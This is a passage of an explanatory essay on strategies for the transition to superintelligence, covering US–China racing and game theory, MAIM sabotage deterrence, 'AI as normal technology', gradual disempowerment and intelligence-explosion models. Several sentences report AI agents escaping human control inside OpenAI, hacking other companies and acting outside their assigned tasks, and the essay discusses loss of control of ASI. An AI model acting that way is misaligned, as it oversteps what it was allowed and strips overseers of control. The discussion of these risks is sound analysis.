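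Getting these tools early would not guarantee better decisions. An AI that people rely on for information could mislead them, and a government with authoritarian leanings could use better forecasts to entrench itself before the public knew the technology existed. A tool that helps some groups cooperate could also help them collude against everyone else. In the discussion of Vaintrob's post, one commenter points out that checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than devising one that doesn't, which would favour the public if proposals were visible and people knew what to look for.

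## The view that the transition is a contest between states

Some strategists expect governments to treat approaching superintelligence as a matter of national survival rather than leave it to companies, because the first country to build it might be able to dominate all the others. These strategists disagree about what a government should do. Some want it to win the race, some want rivals to deter each other by threatening sabotage, and others want both sides to hold back. Most of them use "ASI" to mean AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than DeepMind's definition, which compares AI with large organisations.

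### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his claim that superintelligence would give its owners "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". On this view, the United States could not allow China to build it first, and a coalition of democracies should build it before any authoritarian state does. Supporters add that a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work.

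Others soon proposed similar ideas. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A month later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

The argument works only if ASI arrives suddenly. If military capability improved gradually, rivals could match each step or intervene before the leader pulled away. The leader's ASI would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since the leader could not safely dominate a rival that could still destroy its cities.

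American officials now often talk about AI as a race. President Trump has said that beating China is what matters most in it (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

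Katzke and Futerman distinguish keeping a general technological lead from racing to ASI. A country could stay ahead in chips and in using AI in its factories and armed forces without trying to build ASI as fast as possible. But the same companies, chips and models serve both aims, so a rival might not be able to tell which one a government was pursuing.

### Why racing could defeat its purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that ASI would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the country that does it.

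One danger is war, because a nuclear-armed rival would see an American ASI project as a threat to its existence. It might prefer a limited attack on data centres or chip factories to waiting for the project to succeed. The United States could avoid this if the rival didn't understand what ASI meant, but then there would be nobody to race against. It could try to hide the project, but the enormous data centres would be hard to conceal. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but in such a close race neither side could spare time for safety. Better security wouldn't remove the problem, because a rival that can't keep pace by stealing the research has more reason to attack.

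Racing also makes the resulting ASI harder to control. An ASI able to overpower a superpower's armed forces could also overpower the country that built it. It would probably have to improve very quickly to gain such an advantage, which would leave little time to develop and test ways to control it.

Even a controlled ASI could end democracy in the country that won. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could stage a coup. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, adds that secret projects are easier for governments willing to restrict their researchers' movements and communications around the clock. A secret race would therefore favour authoritarian states, which Aschenbrenner wanted to beat.

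### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

A supporter of racing could accept all this and still think a race is inevitable. Katzke and Futerman answer with a simple game in which two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. The right-hand column below uses their payoffs, and the middle column changes only the payoff for racing alone. Higher numbers are better.

| Choices | Racing alone seems safe | Racing alone seems dangerous |
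|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each | 10 each |
| One races, the other holds back | 12 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

(Their printed table gives the 2 to the country that holds back, but their description of the game works only with the numbers as shown here.)

If racing alone seems safe, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1, although each would get 10 if both held back. Neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back, because the other would do better by breaking it.

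If being the only one to race seems dangerous, the two countries face a trust dilemma. A country that expects its rival to race should still race, but one that expects its rival to hold back gets a payoff of 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are then both stable, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

A state moves from the first game to the second when it comes to believe that winning is too likely to end in disaster. Suppose a safe victory is worth 12, while a victory that leads to war, loss of control or a coup is worth 0. If the chance of such a disaster is *d*, racing alone is worth:

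12 × (1 − *d*)

This falls below 10, the value of mutual restraint, when *d* is more than one in six, or about 17%.

The same belief determines how much a state has to trust its rival. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs a state should hold back when:

10*p* > 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*)

That is true whenever *p* is above one in nine. They conclude that an agreement could work even with far from perfect inspections. But a payoff of 2 for racing alone implies a chance of disaster of about 83% on the scale used here. If leaders put that chance at 25%, racing alone would be worth 9, and they should hold back only if they thought their rival more likely than not to do the same. At just over 17%, they would need to be almost certain of it. Leaders who are only moderately worried about ASI would therefore need much better inspections than the paper's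 numbers suggest.

The two governments will also avoid a race only if both worry that ASI is dangerous. If one thinks ASI is safe enough to race for, the other does better by racing too, no matter how dangerous it thinks ASI is. Persuading a rival of the danger is therefore valuable, but the rival may suspect that the warnings are a trick to slow it down.

In another example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI instead, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back if it thought the chance of losing control was above 20%, or the chance of China building ASI was below 10%.

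### Deterrence through sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy that relies less on trust. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which might mean secretly spoiling its training runs or, at the extreme, physically attacking its data centres. Rivals would have reason to act whether or not they expected the state to control its ASI, since either outcome would threaten them. If every state knows this, none should try to gain dominance this way.

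The strategy has two other parts: keeping dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists and other hostile groups, and staying competitive with rivals. But Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* identifies the threat of sabotage as the main mechanism. The threat works only if rivals can see a project, damage it, and know when it has gone too far.

Rivals can count data centres, but they may not learn what is running inside until a company announces it, as with the Navier–Stokes proof. Even good evidence might not lead to quick action. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* notes that two years passed between a defector revealing the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme and foreign governments carrying out inspections.

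Mazarr, who studies deterrence at the research organisation RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks would be less drastic, but developers save copies of a model as they train it and could often resume training from one. A saboteur might therefore delay a rival by only weeks or months, and would need repeated successful attacks to extend the delay.

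Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack, as Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* treats a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat as conditions for deterrence, and finds that the current MAIM proposal doesn't meet the conditions for stability. Rivals could set the red line at full automation of AI research, but companies are automating that research gradually, so it is unclear when a foreign government should act.

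### The pressure to strike early

Mazarr notes that a state with superintelligence might be able to block an attack. Its rivals would therefore have to attack before it reached that point, when their evidence was weaker.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that a rival is about to cross the line. An intelligence agency detects this 90% of the time, but it also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other months. In 1,000 months it would raise about 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so about 85% of its alarms would be wrong. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a rival that was not about to cross the line, while one that waited for confirmation might act too late. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

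The comparison with the Cold War also has a weakness. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could destroy enough of the other's weapons in a first strike to prevent retaliation. MAIM requires each side to remain able to strike first, so Mazarr concludes that it reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. States would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the practical question is how to make those threats less dangerous. The original strategy, which Hendrycks co-wrote, includes ways to do this. Governments could tell one another in advance how they would escalate, which would make the line clearer. They could also allow outsiders some view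 of their data centres, to reduce false alarms, and build the data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM invents a new danger, since leaders who feared for their country's survival might well consider sabotage anyway. It is a weaker answer to doubts about whether sabotage would work. Openness would help an honest state reassure its rivals, but a state determined to cheat could show them one data centre and use another. The two governments would also have to cooperate to agree on steps of escalation, and that much cooperation would make a treaty easier too.

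The critics' two objections are also in tension with each other. If sabotage is as impractical as Mazarr believes, leaders should rarely be tempted to try it, which makes the hair-trigger balance less likely. Both objections can hold only if leaders overestimate what sabotage could achieve or are desperate enough to try it anyway, either of which is plausible in a crisis.

### Mutual restraint and resilience

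Mazarr proposes an alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, which assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single advance would give one country complete dominance. Validating discoveries and manufacturing new products could still take years. Mazarr expects the main danger to come from a growing series of separate incidents, such as an engineered pathogen, an attack on critical infrastructure or an AI system that escapes control. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little to prevent most of them.

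The United States and China would begin by formally promising not to attack each other's AI projects. They could also coordinate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists with biological weapons. Each would gather intelligence on the other's progress and invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, they would strengthen their defences, with better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, disaster recovery plans, and AI facilities that could survive an attack. If neither side believed the other could suddenly cripple it, neither would have much reason to strike first.

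Many of these defences would be useful even if superintelligence never came. But some parts of the plan conflict. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities to protect them, but this would make it harder to reassure a rival about what the facilities were being used for. A rival may also see an effort to "avoid falling decisively behind" as racing, particularly if both governments want a margin of safety.

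Mazarr's strategy also depends on the assumption that progress will be gradual. Mazarr acknowledges that leaders' beliefs matter as much as the facts, and that a sudden threshold could tempt leaders into violence. The strategy has some protection against such a shock, but a promise not to attack would be very hard to keep if one country expected to lose its nuclear deterrent within months.

### Abundance and the value of dominance

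In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, K. Eric Drexler says advanced AI could give rival countries a reason to stop racing. He argues that no country can confidently predict how fast AI will advance, what weapons its rivals will develop, or who would win a war in which both sides used AI. He adds that AI could produce so much wealth that a secure share of it would be worth more than a gamble on controlling everything.

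More wealth doesn't automatically make dominance less attractive. Under the square-root utility function from the earlier bargain between rivals, a hundredfold increase in total wealth makes a guaranteed share and a gamble on the whole each ten times as valuable, so the choice between them doesn't change. Drexler's argument is much stronger if there is a point at which countries have enough. If a country could satisfy nearly all its wants with an amount equal to today's world economy, it would need only 1% of the total in a world a hundred times richer.

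Wealth can't satisfy a desire to be more powerful than everyone else, and a rich country can still fear its neighbours. Drexler answers that AI could also help countries build defensive systems on an enormous scale and verify what others were building. They could deploy their defences together, so that nobody gained an advantage along the way.

Drexler proposes that governments prepare detailed plans now and switch away from competition late in the race, when the risks have become obvious but before a crisis. This is easier to accept politically than abandoning competition today, which would be unrealistic, but it leaves little room for error. The countries would have to change course after AI had become capable enough to build the defences and before either side thought it was about to win.

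### US–China relations in late 2026

The United States is competing with China while cooperating with it in limited ways. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the name makes the dialogue sound more ambitious than it is. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other.

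Bessent also expects the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed at their next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account, reported by AsiaOne.

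These measures could prevent some misunderstandings. For example, a government could use the alert channel to explain that an AI cyberattack was an accident before its rival retaliated. But the agreements Bessent described don't limit how capable either country may make its AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI regulation while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

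Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. The US already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres elsewhere. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes rules that require overseas data centres to identify their users if they serve companies from China and several other countries. The rules also add licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying the rules would help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

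The best American AI chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, and guessed that China was "probably many years behind". If China catches up, the United States will lose much of its power to slow Chinese AI by withholding chips.

Chip controls and diplomacy can interfere with each other. Trump suggested that the Commerce Department might have delayed one set of restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said that the new curbs and an unfinished tariff deal threatened the improvement in relations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two countries' trade truce runs until January 10, 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

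Chip controls could support either racing or restraint. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States builds an ASI despite a 10% risk of losing control of it, because it sees a 20% chance that China will otherwise build one. If chip controls cut that chance to 5%, the United States would do better to wait until it could reduce its own risk. Its lead would then provide time for safety work, as supporters of racing have promised, but only if the government were willing to use the time that way. The Straits Times reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

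## The view that AI will change society gradually, without a leap

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and predict that it will transform society over decades. They expect people to stay in control of AI throughout, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject the idea that AI will cross a threshold after which everything changes quickly, an assumption behind plans to ban superintelligence, race towards it or sabotage a rival's project.

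*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, says that AI's effects will be slow even if its abilities advance rapidly. This does not mean that AI is unimportant or about to stop improving. The view should therefore be judged by how quickly people and organisations change what they do, not by whether a new model is a disappointment or a breakthrough.

### From invention to everyday use

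Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods, such as large language models, from the development of products that use them. Adoption comes later, when people learn to use the products and organisations rearrange their work. Different things limit the speed of each stage. A model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's work is different from answering exam questions, so somebody has to build a product reliable enough for legal work. Lawyers then have to learn to use it, and courts may have to change their rules.

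Electricity changed industry gradually. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around many small motors. Some institutions hardly change at all. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

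People may not use a new model even when a company gives hundreds of millions of them access overnight. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, less than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. In slides presented at a World Bank conference, Narayanan cited estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The slides give the resulting gain in labour productivity as 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, about a quarter of the share of working hours spent using AI. These figures predate the models of 2026.

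Radiology is Narayanan's favourite example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models but has hired 55% more radiologists, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025). Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a list of tasks.

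Many AI researchers also expect a long delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey whose median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 but would not fully automate labour until 2116. In a survey one year earlier, the forecast for full automation was 2164, so these opinions are unstable.

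### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), argue that the word "intelligence" blurs capability and power. Power is the ability to change one's surroundings, and it depends on money, legal authority and physical access as well as on capability. If an AI designs a better power station, building it still requires land, permits and suppliers. The AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design.

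Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass people at most real tasks. Enormous amounts of calculation improve play in chess, but they think this is true of few other activities. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, objected that there was no evolutionary pressure for people to become as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends on training and tools more than biology, and that expert teams already forecast nearly as well as the available data allow.

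However, an AI system doesn't have to acquire power by itself if people give it access to their computers, money and laboratories because it is useful. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that people can control AI without aligning it. The 2025 guide states that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That claim has become difficult to defend since agents escaped human control inside OpenAI and began hacking other companies.

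### Resilience instead of a plan for one event

If AI's effects arrive gradually and in unexpected places, a government can't prepare for them by planning for a single transition. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts.

Kapoor and Narayanan defend this policy most fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepted that AI would affect jobs slowly, but thought its dangers might justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was at least partly feasible because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck,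 and that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. A society that relied on restricting access would therefore be badly exposed when the restrictions failed.

Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, rewards for reporting software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Programs that can find far more software flaws than a person could have been freely available for years, and they became core tools for defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little of this work, because it requires many agencies to cooperate. They also accept that a few months' delay can help defenders prepare. These measures build resilience, which is a good policy for harms that a society can survive, but it doesn't address the failure that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, which would leave nobody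 to recover.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan have since founded a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects. In its announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they criticise both people who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly and people who reply only that clinical trials take years, because they want to know how to make the trials faster.

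### Superhuman services without a superhuman agent

In a 2019 report on comprehensive AI services, K. Eric Drexler explains how AI could become superhuman without any single system to control. Companies build AI services for particular jobs, such as translating a document or designing a chip, each with a limited budget and a deadline. Other services could develop new ones on request. Together, the services might outperform people at everything, including AI research, although none would have long-term goals of its own.

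In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler still describes advanced AI as a range of services. He adds that people need not trust any one of them, because systems with different biases can check one another. But he doesn't share Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale, and suggests that AI could transform military forces in years, or even months.

Current AI fits this picture only in part. OpenAI gave its Navier–Stokes agents a specific problem and got a proof, much as a customer would order one from a service. However, one general model did work that Drexler's scheme would divide among specialised systems. Customers also have a reason to prefer agents that can work for days without supervision, since supervision costs money. And the OpenAI break-ins showed that agents given a limited assignment can still act outside it.

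### When today's abilities become cheap

Falling costs could transform a great deal of work even without better models, as in the cognitive industrialization that Genewein and colleagues describe. At their estimated fourfold fall in computing costs each year, an AI project that uses $1 billion of computing today would become affordable to almost anyone within ten years:

| Years from now | Computing cost of the same work |
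|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion |
| 2 | $62.5 million |
| 4 | $3.9 million |
| 6 | $244,000 |
| 8 | $15,000 |
| 10 | $950 |

The result depends heavily on how fast costs fall. If they only halved each year, the same work would still cost about $1 million after ten years. Prices for AI of a given quality have fallen more than fourfold a year since 2023. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of 5 to 13 times a year, though part of that decline comes from competition between sellers.

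Users may not save as much as the table suggests. Much useful work might require newer models that need far more computing power, and companies might use most of the extra capacity for AI research. In competitive areas such as cybersecurity, lower prices may lead both attackers and defenders to use more AI. Tasks that still needed a person would delay the rest, which would increase the pressure to automate them too.

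This scenario supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that much of AI's effect comes from wide use rather than from the newest model. It also shows why slow progress at the frontier would not guarantee safety. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. Once such a run costs a few dollars, criminals can afford it too, and they could exploit the flaws instead of repairing them.

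### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improved slowly and no system ever tried to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people's participation. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. People can withhold this participation by going on strike or refusing orders. If AI does the work instead, people lose that leverage.

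People could gradually lose influence to AI without anyone intending it. A firm that lets AI make its decisions may undercut one that waits for a manager's approval, and the slower firm must then copy it or close. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Losing influence in one area can also cause people to lose it in another, for example when companies that no longer need many workers spend their profits on lobbying.

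People might not notice that they are losing economic leverage, because they could be getting richer. Suppose wages make up half of national income, and AI then makes the economy ten times larger while total wages double. Workers can buy twice as much, but wages are now only 10% of national income. A general strike would threaten a much smaller share of the economy, and the government could manage without taxing wages.

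Some alignment researchers reply that AI which faithfully served its users would warn them if automation was eroding their leverage, and would help them organise. This reply is strong if most people have access to capable advisers. But a firm that understands the problem still can't stop automating while its competitors continue. People would need laws that bind every firm, and would have to get them passed while they still had leverage.

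The argument may also exaggerate how much influence depends on being useful. Most pensioners no longer work, but in many democracies they have considerable political power because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it discovered oil, while some other oil-rich states never became democratic. This suggests that rights can survive if they are well established before the wealth arrives. However, pensioners live among workers whom the state needs, and every democracy so far has needed most of its citizens.

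Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain necessary and to spend more and more of their work controlling AI. In a Substack post, Narayanan predicts that AI will take over any task people can specify, while people do the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. He considers this human bottleneck necessary for staying in control. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* objects that the Industrial Revolution is a poor precedent, because people who lost physical work to machines could move to mental work, but it is unclear what people would move to after that. Gradual disempowerment is a further difficulty, since a firm that sees its human staff as a bottleneck has a commercial reason to remove them.

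### The evidence from 2026

Recent change in mathematics is hard to call gradual. Bauschard (2026) recounts in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that in late November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that in the same week Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computational complexity, five hours apart. But most of Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits don't apply to mathematics, because a proof doesn't have to win over customers or go through a clinical trial. The results show how fast a field can move without those limits, but not how many other fields resemble mathematics.

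The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its progress in fields where computers can check the answers (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between checkable tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), even Patel calls it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

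Cyberattacks are stronger evidence that harm can spread quickly. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the spring's daily rate, and many of the breaches probably involved AI. Kapoor and Narayanan had already conceded in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that attackers don't have to go through slow organisational adoption, so the increase doesn't contradict their theory, but it does mean that harms can arrive years before the matching benefits. Their preferred remedy seems to hold up better, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies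 tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

Job market data fit the gradual view better than the idea of a sudden leap, though the findings are mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found no clear drop in total employment there. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to other causes. None of these findings looks like sudden mass unemployment, but they can't show that gradual change is safe, because gradual disempowerment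 might also begin with firms hiring fewer beginners.

Scientists report the kind of bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. AI has made ideas easier to generate, but laboratories still have to test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

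Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious in their claims about recursive improvement. In 2025 they wrote that it would not produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside its technical design. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved recursive improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive improvement breaks the pattern. The later Substack post suggests that regulating fully closed loops, in which AI improves itself without people, would be better than limiting computing power.

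People who expect a fast takeoff worry most about the event that exception covers, so the two sides now disagree mainly about how likely it is. The researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20% and expects full automation only around 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, but in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the two agreed that society needs a plan for such an explosion.

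## How long the intermediate period would last

Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over which of two effects is stronger. As AI gets better, it can do more of the research that improves it, which speeds up progress. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. If the first effect is stronger, the period between AGI and ASI might last only a year or two. If the second is stronger, it could last decades, unless growth in hardware makes up the difference.

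### A model of the software loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better and faster AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds still better systems. A toy model shows when this loop would speed up and when it would slow down.

Suppose AI does all of a company's research, and the company never buys another chip. *A* is the level of its software, so when *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much research in a month. *C* is all the research effort the company has ever put in. An exponent, *r*, links the two:

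A = C^r

Each time total effort doubles, software doubles *r* times. After any doubling of software, AI does twice as much research a month, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *r* is below 1, each takes longer.

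Six months is a reasonable guess for the first doubling. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that AI algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year, which means they double in efficiency every five to eight months. If *r* is 1.5, the second doubling takes 4.8 months and the third 3.8, and the total for all doublings is only about 29 months. If *r* is 0.7, the second takes 8.1 months and the third 10.9, and progress continues but keeps slowing.

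| *r* | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 2.2 years |

With *r* at 1.5, the model reaches infinity in month 29, which no real process could do. The twenty-first doubling would have to take less than two days, while training a large model takes weeks or months. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, but every experiment takes some time, and a fixed set of chips can do only so much useful work. As software approached the best possible for its hardware, *r* would fall. Genewein and colleagues expect such limits to bend the curve into an S shape, but nobody knows where. The bend could come far above ASI, so a limit is only a weak reason to expect a long intermediate period.

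The length of the period also depends on how many doublings separate AGI from ASI. If the gap is three doublings, crossing it takes about 15 months with *r* at 1.5 and 25 months with *r* at 0.7. If the gap is ten doublings, crossing it takes about two years at the higher value of *r* and 27 years at the lower. The gap could be small if a large group of human-level systems can amount to a superintelligence, as the arithmetic of a million copies suggests.

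Even a slow software loop would not guarantee that the intermediate period lasts decades, because companies also keep buying more chips. If chips and spending keep growing at their present rates, hardware alone would increase effective compute a thousandfold in a little over five years. The period would therefore be very long only if hardware growth also slowed, or if a thousandfold increase in compute achieved less than one might expect.

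### Estimates of *r*

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked for evidence about *r* by comparing past improvements in software with the growth of the research effort behind them. They concluded that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. In a related model published the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

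If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold improvement would take about fifteen months at the top of that range, three years at the central estimate, and roughly 9,000 years at the bottom.

Davidson and three co-authors consider several feedback loops at once in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). For instance, better software can help people design better chips, and better chips speed up software research. Loops that would each fade alone can sustain one another. An *r* below 1 for software would therefore not rule out an explosion, though one that depended on new chips would have to wait for factories to make them.

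Past data on *r* also mix returns on research effort with returns on hardware, because AI companies increased their research staff and computing power at the same time. The toy model keeps hardware fixed, so the right value of *r* for it may be lower than the historical one.

### Experiments that need computing power

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, and the tests run on scarce chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show how the two inputs combine:

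software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI multiplies research labour by ten and the chips stay the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. A thousand times as much labour makes it about 45 times as fast. This is still a large acceleration, but the loop in the toy model now speeds up only if *r* is above about 1.8 instead of 1. With *r* at 1.5, the second doubling takes 6.5 months instead of 4.8, and progress gradually slows instead of accelerating.

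Greenblatt's formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for some of the missing computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in 2025 with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their first method gave an elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, a measure of how easily a company can replace one with the other, of about 2.6. At that value, the two are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop the loop.

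Their second method assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. This lowered the estimate to around zero, which means that labour and computing power are needed in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. A million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

So how much this slows progress depends largely on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in a large model. Ten years of data from four companies can't settle that question. AI researchers might also get more out of their experiments by choosing them better, catching bugs before a run begins and stopping hopeless runs early.

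Better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If every doubling of efficiency halves that requirement, research compute in effect doubles along with labour, and the original toy model applies again. Companies lose this gain if they must test ideas on ever larger models to learn anything.

### Chips, money, energy and data

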